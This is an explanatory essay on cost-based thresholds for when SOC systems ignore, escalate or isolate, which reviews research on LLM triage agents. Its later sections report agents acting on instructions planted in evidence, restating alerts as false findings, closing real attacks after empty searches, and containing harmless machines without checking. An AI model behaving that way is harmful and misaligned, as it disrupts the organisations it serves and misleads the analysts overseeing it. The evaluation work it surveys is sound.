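Most SOCs can also pass the alert to an analyst. The idea of giving a classifier a third option comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to read a character. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model and its optimal rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should decline whenever the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it decides only below 20% or above 80%.

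That version assigns the same cost to both kinds of error, and an attack, unlike a rejected character, might get worse while it waits for review. The SOC's choice therefore involves four costs: *M* for a missed attack, *D* for the disruption from isolating a harmless machine, *r* for an analyst's review, and *d* for the extra harm an attacker does while the case waits for review. If the analyst is always right, the options have the following costs.

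| Choice | Cost if it is an attack | Cost if it is harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | *M* | 0 | *pM* |
| Ask | *r* + *d* | *r* | *r* + *pd* |
| Isolate | 0 | *D* | (1 − *p*)*D* |

Asking is cheaper than ignoring when *r* + *pd* < *pM*, so the SOC should ask rather than ignore when

*p* > *r* / (*M* − *d*).

Isolating is cheaper than asking when (1 − *p*)*D* < *r* + *pd*, so it should isolate rather than ask when

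*p* > (*D* − *r*) / (*D* + *d*).

Setting *M* = *D* = 1, *d* = 0 and *r* = *c* gives Chow's rule again.

This example uses invented costs of *M* = 10,000, *r* = 50 and *d* = 2,000, with *D* = 500 for a laptop and 20,000 for a production server. For both machines, asking becomes cheaper than ignoring at a probability of 50/8,000, or about 0.6%. Isolating becomes cheaper than asking at 450/2,500, or 18%, for the laptop and at 19,950/22,000, or about 91%, for the server. The table shows the average cost of each option at four probabilities.

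| Malice probability | Ignore | Ask | Isolate laptop | Isolate server | Cheapest for laptop | Cheapest for server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 60 | 498 | 19,900 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 450 | 18,000 | Ask | Ask |
| 60% | 6,000 | 1,250 | 200 | 8,000 | Isolate | Ask |
| 95% | 9,500 | 1,950 | 25 | 1,000 | Isolate | Isolate |

With no analyst to ask, the two-choice rule would set the isolation threshold at 5% for the laptop and 67% for the server. The option to ask raises both thresholds because a quick review can prevent many needless isolations.

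How much the thresholds rise depends heavily on the cost of delay. If waiting does no harm (*d* = 0), the laptop's isolation threshold goes from 18% to 90%, because a review costs only 50. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes when software acted alone and 28.7 minutes with human review. In a SOC that worked at those speeds, *d* would be the damage an intruder could do in about 20 extra minutes. It would be much larger at night if nobody read the queue until morning.

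If *r* exceeds *D*(*M* − *d*)/(*D* + *M*), asking costs too much to be worthwhile at any probability. This limit is 381 for the laptop and 5,333 for the server.

### Which costs to count

The model assigns no cost to isolating a machine that really is under attack. This is reasonable if staff would have to take the machine offline to clean it anyway, because the outage would happen whatever the SOC decided. If they could clean it while it runs, isolation causes an avoidable outage whether or not the attack is real. The SOC would then pay 20,000 to prevent 10,000 of damage, which is a loss even if it is certain of the attack. Elkan calls a set of costs unreasonable if a correct decision costs more than the corresponding mistake, since the cheapest policy is then to make the same decision every time. He also warns that it is easy to measure costs from different starting points, and recommends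 comparing every outcome with the position before the decision.

*M* should also include only the damage that the action would prevent. If isolation interrupts only 70% of attacks, as in the earlier example, the preventable damage falls from 10,000 to an average of 7,000. With *d* unchanged, asking then beats ignoring only above a probability of 1%. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes an AI system that chooses responses to attacks by ranking them on a score that combines how well they contain the attack, how much they disrupt the business and how much they cost to carry out.

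### Acting first and asking afterwards

The cost of a wrong isolation depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the laptop's outage costs 100 an hour and normally lasts five hours, until the user's complaint reaches someone who can release the machine. That gives the *D* of 500 used above. If an analyst reviews every isolation within half an hour, a mistake costs at most 50, and the SOC has a fourth option of isolating the laptop immediately and asking afterwards.

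Isolating first and reviewing afterwards costs 50 for the review plus (1 − *p*) × 50 for the possible mistake, and it avoids the harm from delay. It costs less than asking first when *p* is above 50/2,050, or 2.4%. Isolating without review is cheaper only when *p* is above 89%, because mistakes are then too rare to justify the analyst's time. For the server, half an hour offline would cost 2,000 on the same assumptions, so isolating first would cost less than asking first only when *p* is above 50%.

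The calculation assumes that the harm grows steadily with time. But a half-hour interruption to a server can ruin a job that took all night, and some machines may not recover from isolation without help, so an action can be hard to reverse even if the analyst can press "release". *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed AI agent for SOCs, must write a script to undo each action it recommends. The design also tests containment on a simplified copy of the network and requires a person to approve any configuration change. Requiring approval is sensible for the server, but if the rule also covered laptops, the SOC would lose the benefit of acting before the analyst has looked.

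### Reviewers who make mistakes

Analysts are sometimes wrong, especially when they see the same ambiguous logs as the AI system. Medicine has a similar problem with imperfect diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Pauker and Kassirer developed for choosing between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. A doctor should test only when the result could change the decision. That excludes cases where the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, or so likely that treatment would be justified even after a negative result.

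An analyst's review can take the place of the test. Suppose the analyst recognises a share *s* of attacks and wrongly isolates a share *f* of harmless machines. The SOC should then ask rather than ignore above

(*r* + *fD*) / (*s*(*M* − *d*) + *fD*),

and isolate rather than ask above

((1 − *f*)*D* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*D* + *sd* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 5% (both invented), the laptop's thresholds change from 0.6% and 18% to 1% and 13%. Isolating it immediately becomes more attractive because a review might miss the attack. The server's thresholds become 13% and 87%. The lower one rises from 0.6% because a reviewer who needlessly isolates 5% of harmless servers adds 1,000 to the average cost of a harmless case.

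If a SOC followed the formula literally, it would ignore a 10% chance that the production server is under attack. A better response is to change how the review works. The calculation assumes the analyst's error rate is the same for every machine, but a SOC can require stronger evidence before anyone isolates a server, which lowers *f*. It can also have the analyst gather information that the AI system lacked, for example by phoning the administrator whose account ran the commands.

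### When people disagree about the costs

No agreed figure exists for the loss caused by a missed attack. Computer scientists who study "three-way decisions", a general theory of accepting, rejecting or deferring, also calculate pairs of thresholds from losses. Liu, Yao and Li identify estimating these losses as a main difficulty in applying one such model.

People's stated thresholds can also differ greatly from the ones their own estimates imply. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors put their threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis at a probability somewhere between 20% and 50%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment are around 2% to 3%. One suggested reason is that people feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they fail to prevent. The evidence for this is mixed. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including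 cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. In a study of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the threshold was slightly lower with these factors (2.0%) than without them (2.9%).

A SOC manager who would have to answer for an outage might similarly demand 90% certainty when the cost estimates imply 18%. The manager may be overreacting or considering something the formula leaves out, such as staff refusing to use the tool after a few bad isolations. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* tries to make such judgments explicit by having people weigh the harms directly.

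Some disagreements make no difference to the decision. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for isolating a machine doesn't depend on *M*, so the SOC can choose between isolating and asking without agreeing on how much harm a breach would do. It does need an estimate of *d*, the harm from delay. If some staff put this at 500 and others at 8,000, the laptop's threshold could be between 5% and 45%. The invented laptop from the first section, at 85%, would be above the threshold on either estimate. The estimates could lead to different decisions only for alerts scored between 5% and 45%, and there may be few of these if most scores are close to 0% or 100%.

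A SOC can also choose a policy by comparing the consequences of different policies under several sets of costs. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) similarly compares containment policies trained on different rewards, measuring their average cost and their regret, which is how much more they cost than perfect decisions would have. Policies trained with balanced rewards were more stable as traffic changed than policies trained mainly to catch attacks or mainly to avoid false positives. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need to specify costs by limiting the share of cases a classifier may decline to decide. In a SOC, that limit would depend on how many cases analysts have time to review.

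### Average and marginal precision

Many SOCs avoid estimating costs by setting a precision target, such as "isolate automatically if 98% of isolations are correct". CrowdStrike's researchers defined their confidence tiers this way. Staff can check a precision target against past cases, and it doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

The target applies to the average of all the cases above the threshold, however, while the cost rule applies to the case exactly at the threshold. These can be far apart. Suppose that 1,000 alerts exceed a threshold and 20 of them are harmless, so precision is 98%. Of the 950 highest-scoring alerts, 8 are harmless. The other 12 harmless alerts are among the 50 closest to the threshold, where precision is only 76%. (All these numbers are invented.)

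If the alerts concern production servers, isolating those last 50 machines costs 12 × 20,000, or 240,000. Having a perfect reviewer check them first would cost 2,500 in analysts' time and 76,000 in harm from delay, a total of 78,500. The SOC meets its 98% target and still wastes more than 160,000. For laptops, the same target is too strict. Isolating the last 50 costs only 6,000, and the SOC would save money by also isolating many laptops whose alerts fall below the threshold.

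The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows a similar gap. When the software contained everything with a confidence of at least 80%, it took 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrong, for a precision of about 88%. At a 95% threshold, it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. The two extra actions a day at the lower threshold therefore included about 0.7 wrong ones, so only about 65% of them were right (calculated from rounded figures).

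Under a precision target, the threshold for doubtful cases also depends on how many unrelated, clear-cut cases there are. If a computer worm triggers another 1,000 unmistakable alerts, a 98% target allows about 20 more mistakes. The SOC could then lower its threshold and isolate more machines on doubtful evidence, even though that evidence is no stronger than before. To prevent this, the SOC can measure precision separately for alerts just above the threshold and compare it with the cost-based figure.

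### Threshold or calibration?

A cost-based threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

Calibration errors matter most when they put an alert on the wrong side of a threshold. In the earlier calibration example, 70% of the alerts rated at 95% were attacks. The server's threshold is 91%, so the system would isolate these servers at an average cost of 6,000 each, when asking would have cost 1,450. The laptop's threshold is 18%, well below both 95% and 70%, so the same error doesn't change the decision.

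*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, published in January 2026, tested calibration and cost-based thresholds together. It treated each record in UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, as an alert to escalate or close. A missed attack cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1, which gives an escalation threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. The study trained two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, and compared three ways of using their probabilities. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for logistic regression first, then the random forest.

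| Condition | Probabilities | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Raw | 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 | 249,889 / 286,034 |
| "Misaligned" | Raw | 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 | 334,185 / 282,771 |
| "Aligned" | Calibrated | 9.1% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 | 43,256 / 18,777 |

The "aligned" condition cut costs by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest (calculated). The paper attributes this to the combination of calibrated confidence, a cost-based threshold and a safety rule for uncertain alerts. But the threshold changed along with the calibration, and no condition used raw probabilities with a 9.1% threshold. Lowering the threshold that far should prevent many missed attacks by itself, so the experiment does not show how much calibration helped.

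The safety rule can't have helped. It escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, even one below the threshold, but with a threshold of 9.1%, the system already escalates all of those alerts. The rule could make a difference only if the threshold were above 45%, which would require a missed attack to cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm.

The comparison also favours the "aligned" condition because the study scored every condition with the costs it had used to set the "aligned" threshold. Simply escalating every alert might have done well too. It would miss no attacks and would cost 1 per harmless alert, so it would beat the "aligned" logistic regression on any test set with fewer than 43,256 harmless alerts.

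The study simulated its analysts. The researchers had designed a study with 40 participants but had not yet run it. The simulation represents an analyst who trusts raw confidence too much by a 70% threshold, and assumes that analysts in the "aligned" condition always follow the recommendation. The simulated harm from misplaced trust is inconsistent, since raising the threshold from 50% to 70% increased the cost by a third for logistic regression but reduced it slightly for the random forest. The simulation does support the narrower point that a 50% threshold can lead to very high costs when missed attacks cost much more than false alarms.

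### Thresholds nobody chose

An AI system that decides when to act has a threshold even if nobody has set one, and that threshold can come from the rewards used in training. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* trained a small triage model with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned 0.5 for sending one to review. If *p* is the probability of attack, closing an alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more when *p* is below 40%. With the invented costs above, the SOC should stop closing alerts once *p* reaches 0.6%.

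In all six training runs tested on unfamiliar types of attack, the model wrongly closed more of those alerts after reinforcement learning, 43% to 86% compared with 36% before. The paper suggests that the model had learned the 40% incentive, but this could not be tested because the model always gave the same confidence. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point to about 15% (calculated), had mixed results. One reason is that the training method compares each answer with other answers to the same alert and rescales the differences, so the size of the penalty has no effect when those answers include only closures and reviews.

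Rewards used to score finished models can have the same problem. Barnes gave 1 point for each correct containment action and deducted 0.5 for each wrong one. Ignoring a small deduction for every step, a model gains on average by containing anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being malicious. The total penalty for wrong actions is also capped, so mistakes beyond the cap lose no more points. Of the four models, DeepSeek 3.2 scored highest despite taking a wrong action in 65% of incidents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest even though it contained something harmless least often. Barnes warns that the score alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

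General-purpose language models also have their own thresholds for acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured these thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*, testing eight models on tasks outside security, including predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and whether people would call a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, for example 91%, and recorded how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy. They defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

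The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the model would escalate more than half of cases even with perfectly accurate information, according to the fitted line. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

The study's cost rule is to act when the probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*_ℓ/*c*_w, where *c*_ℓ is the cost of escalating and *c*_w the cost of acting on a wrong prediction. By this rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as escalating, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much (calculated). Neither model had been given these figures. A SOC that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often the system escalates.

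The researchers then tried to get two of the models to use a particular threshold. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%, and measured how often each model chose the option with the lower expected loss.

| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Cost information only | 75.8% | 63.9% |
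| More reasoning only | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Even with stated costs and reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight. The reasoning results come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. With the study's original wording, the trained model made the correct choice 100% of the time on all four main tasks, including predicting film preferences, which it had not been trained on.

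When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At extreme cost ratios, the made-up figure often led to the right choice because any plausible accuracy would have given the same answer. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the threshold of 75% was close to the made-up figures, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to use a probability it was given but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a model trained this way would still need a calibrated probability from another source in a SOC.

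## How much evidence to require before closing an alert or containing a system

An AI system in a security operations center can state a probability of 92% before it has run a single search. If the decision threshold uses only that probability, the system will take the same action as it would after an hour of investigation that produced the same number. Some recent designs therefore add an evidence requirement, a rule that specifies what the system must check before it contains a machine or closes an alert, whatever probability it states.

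Such a rule can be worthwhile even when the probability is calibrated. For the production server in the previous section, a needless isolation costs 20,000 and the isolation threshold is 91%. At a probability of 92%, isolating the server immediately costs 1,600 on average, because 8% of such isolations are needless. If a ten-second look at the maintenance calendar would explain half of the harmless cases (an invented figure), looking first saves about 800 on average.

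### Multiplying the odds

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a rule for deciding, after each new observation, whether to stop and decide or to keep looking. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations, in this case "attack" and "harmless". Each finding *x* has a likelihood ratio, as the empty search did in the laptop example, and the test multiplies these ratios together,

Λₙ = Π P(*x*ᵢ | attack) / P(*x*ᵢ | harmless), over findings 1 to *n*,

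and stops when the product reaches an upper bound *A* or a lower bound *B*. *ConSol* (2025), which uses the test to decide when to stop sampling an LLM's answers, gives the usual choice of bounds:

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

Here α is the acceptable share of harmless cases treated as attacks, and β is the acceptable share of attacks treated as harmless. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the test stops when the likelihood ratio rises to 18 or falls to about 0.105.

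These bounds ignore the base rate. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, findings that multiply to 18 raise the probability of an attack only to 1.8%. A SOC that wants to act at a particular probability needs the Bayesian form of the test, which *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) sets out for a physics experiment. It starts from the prior odds, and the investigation ends when

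prior odds × Λₙ ≥ *p*_U/(1 − *p*_U) or prior odds × Λₙ ≤ *p*_L/(1 − *p*_L),

where *p*_U is the probability for acting and *p*_L the probability for closing.

Suppose the suspicious command ran on the production server, and one in ten alerts from this detection rule is an attack. With the earlier costs, the system should isolate the server if the probability of an attack is above 91% (odds of about 10 to 1) and close the alert if it is below 0.6% (about 1 to 160). These thresholds assume that a single review is available, and they would be further apart if the system could run several quick checks. The table follows one investigation, using invented frequencies.

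| Finding | Seen in attacks | Seen in harmless cases | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| No change planned for this server | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Account signed in from an unfamiliar address | 34% | 2% | 17 | 5.7 | 85% |
| Script switches off security software | 40% | 4% | 10 | 57 | 98% |

The third finding takes the odds past the upper bound, and the system isolates the server. Suppose instead that the system asked an analyst to phone the server's administrator, who said she had run the command herself. If administrators say this in 80% of harmless cases and 1% of attacks, the ratio is 1/80 and the probability falls from 85% to 6.6%. That is still too high to close the alert, because a missed attack costs 200 times as much as a review. The system would need another reassuring finding with a ratio of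 about 1/11, such as an identical script in the IT department's own files.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *ConSol* notes that this result assumes the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. Findings in a security investigation meet neither condition, and a SOC may have few past cases from which to estimate the ratios. The method is therefore better used as a check on reasoning than as an automatic rule.

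An investigation also needs a limit in case the odds never reach either bound. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's test to debates between LLMs and typically stops them after six or eight rounds. It labels debates that reach the limit "capped" to distinguish them from findings of no consensus. Triage systems need the same distinction, and an alert still at 25% when the search budget runs out should go to an analyst.

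### One log counted twice

Multiplying is valid only if each ratio allows for what the system already knows. For two findings *X* and *Y*, the combined ratio is

[P(*X* | attack) / P(*X* | harmless)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, attack) / P(*Y* | *X*, harmless)].

Suppose a second detection product reads the same sign-in record and raises its own alert about the unfamiliar address. It fires whenever the first product does, so its likelihood ratio given the first alert is 1, and the probability should stay at 85%. If the system treats the two alerts as independent, it multiplies the odds by 17 again. The odds rise from 5.7 to 96 and the probability to 99%, so the system isolates the server because it counted one sign-in record twice. At the true probability of 85%, isolating the server costs 3,000 on average, compared with 1,750 for asking an analyst.

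Partial overlap is harder to spot. If the second product also uses the account's history, it might fire in 95% of the attacks and 76% of the harmless cases that the first product flagged. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises the probability to 88%, still below the threshold. A SOC can avoid the worst errors by grouping alerts that come from the same record before it counts them. Double counting may be harder to detect in an LLM, because there may be no formula that shows it. For example, the LLM may read an alert, a ticket quoting the alert and a summary of the ticket, and count one observation three times.

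### Response as a stopping problem

Wald's test assumes that the truth stays fixed while evidence arrives, but an attack can begin at any moment. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models the defender's choice of when to act as a stopping problem under partial observation. The defender can't see whether an intruder is inside the network and has to rely on indirect signs.

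Time passes in steps of 30 seconds. In each step the defender counts severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, then updates *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way. If an intrusion begins in any given step with probability *p*, the new odds are

[*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*] / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)] × P(counts | intrusion) / P(counts | no intrusion).

The second factor is the likelihood ratio again. The first raises the odds over time, because an attack may have started since the last step. Hammar and Stadler set *p* at 1%, so an intrusion begins after 50 minutes on average. If the counts carried no information, *b* would reach 50% in about 35 minutes (calculated). Most SOCs would need a far smaller *p*.

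The defender can take up to three actions, in a fixed order: revoke users' certificates, drop traffic from addresses that the detection software has flagged, and block all incoming traffic. The defender earns points while the service stays up, loses points for every step under intrusion, and gains points for acting during an intrusion. With a single action, the best policy is to act once *b* reaches a threshold. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) also contains this result. With several actions, each has its own threshold, which is never lower than that of an earlier action. So the defender can revoke certificates on weaker evidence than it needs to block all incoming traffic, which cuts off every customer. The proof for several actions requires, roughly, that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion.

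Hammar and Stadler found the thresholds by simulation, repeatedly adjusting them slightly up and down and moving them in the direction that earned more points. The alert counts came from an emulated network of 31 components. A novice attacker who guessed passwords raised the counts clearly above normal. For two more skilled attackers, the counts mostly overlapped with those from periods with no intrusion, so the likelihood ratios are close to 1 and the defender learns little by watching for longer.

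Later work extends the model. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) keeps the series of stops, each with its own threshold. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies partial observation to operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) tracks a separate probability for each component to plan the order in which to treat them. In Hammar and Stadler's version, the defender can only wait for the next counts, whereas an LLM investigator chooses its own searches. If it chooses poorly, *b* may not change no matter how many searches it runs.

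### Evidence rules in practice

The simplest evidence rule is to require a second source. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) proposes a system for protecting SOC agents from misleading evidence, in which software blocks high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two different source identifiers. In tests on four models, misleading evidence spoiled 6% to 13% of response recommendations without the system's defences and 0% to 5% with them. The defences also strip suspicious instructions out of the evidence, so the tests don't show how much the two-source rule contributed. The rule counts identifiers without checking what they support, so two tickets that copy one log entry would satisfy it, as would two records unrelated to the machine in question.

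Counting findings has a similar weakness, because an agent can find more evidence without giving it the right weight. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon Web Services, separates real investigation from "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert as though it had discovered something. Its 794 cases replay 129 patterns taken from past incidents, and an LLM grader credits only findings backed by concrete evidence. The company's own agent made 5.67 new findings per case and recognised 97.1% of real attacks, but it also accepted 26.6% of false alarms as real.

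A finding from an unreliable source has a lower likelihood ratio. Suppose the server's sign-in log shows an unfamiliar address by mistake 5% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. The finding then appears in 37% of attacks and 7% of harmless cases, so its ratio falls from 17 to 5.4. The probability of an attack after two findings is then 64% instead of 85%.

The evidence must also concern the machine or account the action will affect. A log can prove that an attack is under way without showing that a particular server is involved. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, requires a recommendation such as "block the suspicious host" to state a specific action, target and scope before it can change anything. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would require an agent to cite log records that support both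 its chosen actions and its targets, and to predict what would happen if nobody acted.

Closing an alert needs its own strict rule because it usually ends the inquiry. When a system wrongly isolates a laptop, the user complains and somebody investigates. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, and the next sign of the mistake may be stolen data. The rule should therefore require either a specific harmless explanation, such as a software rollout that matches the activity, or a list of completed searches that would probably have found an attack.

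SOCs can write these rules into a model's prompt or enforce them in separate software. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The study had models from two providers draft response plans and checked them for mandatory steps, the required order and human approval. Adding the same policy text to the prompt had opposite effects on the two providers' results. A fixed checking program removed 466 actions that broke the approval rules, and the plans still covered as many of the analysts' own steps as before. The checker can confirm that a plan includes a required step or approval, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence was good.

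Strict evidence requirements also delay the response. If a logging server fails during an attack, a rule that requires its records would prevent the AI system from isolating anything. The system should then pass the case to an analyst or, if the rule allows it, take a brief, reversible action, such as the laptop isolation with a half-hour review described earlier. Missing records should never count as evidence for closing the alert.

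### Closing after an empty search

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test they used to compare five standard agent designs. It replays four days of logs and gives an agent one of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agent decides what to search for before closing or escalating the alert.

One design answers after a few searches, and another searches step by step, choosing each query based on the last result. A third runs three of these step-by-step investigations and takes a majority vote. Two others review their own verdicts, one by writing and answering checking questions. The simplest design did best and still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The design that uses checking questions missed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text.

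Much of the failure comes from the agents' habit, described earlier, of treating empty searches as reassuring. The step-by-step agent dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 98.6% when none did. Across all five agents, 1,148 investigations that found no records ended in closure, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed without any records was about as likely to come from the attack as one picked at random (calculated).

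Agents made more mistakes after reviewing their verdicts. One corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes. Another, which used checking questions, corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 132. Both reviewed their verdicts in the same conversation as the investigation, often without new evidence. Useful evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs.

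### A separate challenger and judge

In AIDA, the researchers' own system, the investigator agent plans the searches, and ordinary software runs them and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. The investigator must then commit to a verdict. The challenger sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the investigator's mistakes. The judge can extend the investigation to at most three rounds. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity, and it needs a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to close an alert.

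AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the standard designs searched about as much before closing as before escalating. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest design. At a SOC with 25,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $2,700 a day (calculated).

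The challenger and judge probably contributed little to the low miss rate. In a test on 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as did the full system (calculated from the reported rates). Adding the challenger and judge reduced needless escalations from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance. On the full set, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. It never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered a second round.

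Better searching and different instructions are more likely causes. AIDA's investigator had a search that returned nothing in 10 of the 225 attack cases, compared with 97 to 208 for the standard designs. Its prompt includes instructions to try other search terms when results are sparse, and a warning that in reconnaissance, when an attacker probes for weaknesses, the alert's own contents may be the only sign. That warning suits this test unusually well, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker probing web servers. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

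The data are also easier to classify than they appear from the headline numbers. In the paper's breakdown, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 187 and 33 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would catch 220 of 225 attacks, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms (calculated).

Only someone who had seen the answers could have written that table, and it would work badly on a network where broken links cause the same errors. But the comparison shows that, for these two rules, the benchmark leaves out a central difficulty of triage, which is separating attacks from benign triggers. Neither rule had any benign triggers, so AIDA's 3.1% is weak evidence of how it would handle them. The result for the standard designs is more reliable, since they dismissed large numbers of attack alerts even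 though the same rule produced no similar benign ones.

A second simulated attack was more varied and included password cracking, data theft and a hidden control program on a web server. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 alerts (95% interval about 76% to 99%, calculated). In the one it missed, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert, and the challenger and judge agreed with the investigator's verdict. On the 300 alerts, performance also depended heavily on the model. AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1, but caught only 9.3% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B.

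### Containing without looking

OpenSec (Barnes, January 2026) tests models that can contain machines while an attack is in progress. A second LLM plays the attacker, which sends a phishing email, steals credentials, moves to another machine, accesses data and tries to send the data out, always in that order. The defending model has 15 steps in which to query logs, read emails and alerts, take containment actions and submit a report. Each piece of evidence is labeled by how trustworthy it is, and some evidence contains planted instructions that several models acted on.

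In the first results, the four models retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions. Barnes's later write-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), adds four models, also with 40 episodes each, and includes results up to 19 February.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions after a check on the target | Average step of first containment |
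|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

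GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a model acting before investigating. It routinely isolated the second machine in the attack's path and blocked harmless billing and HR websites, often without first searching for any mention of them. Barnes suggests that it had learned from its training data which targets usually matter, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

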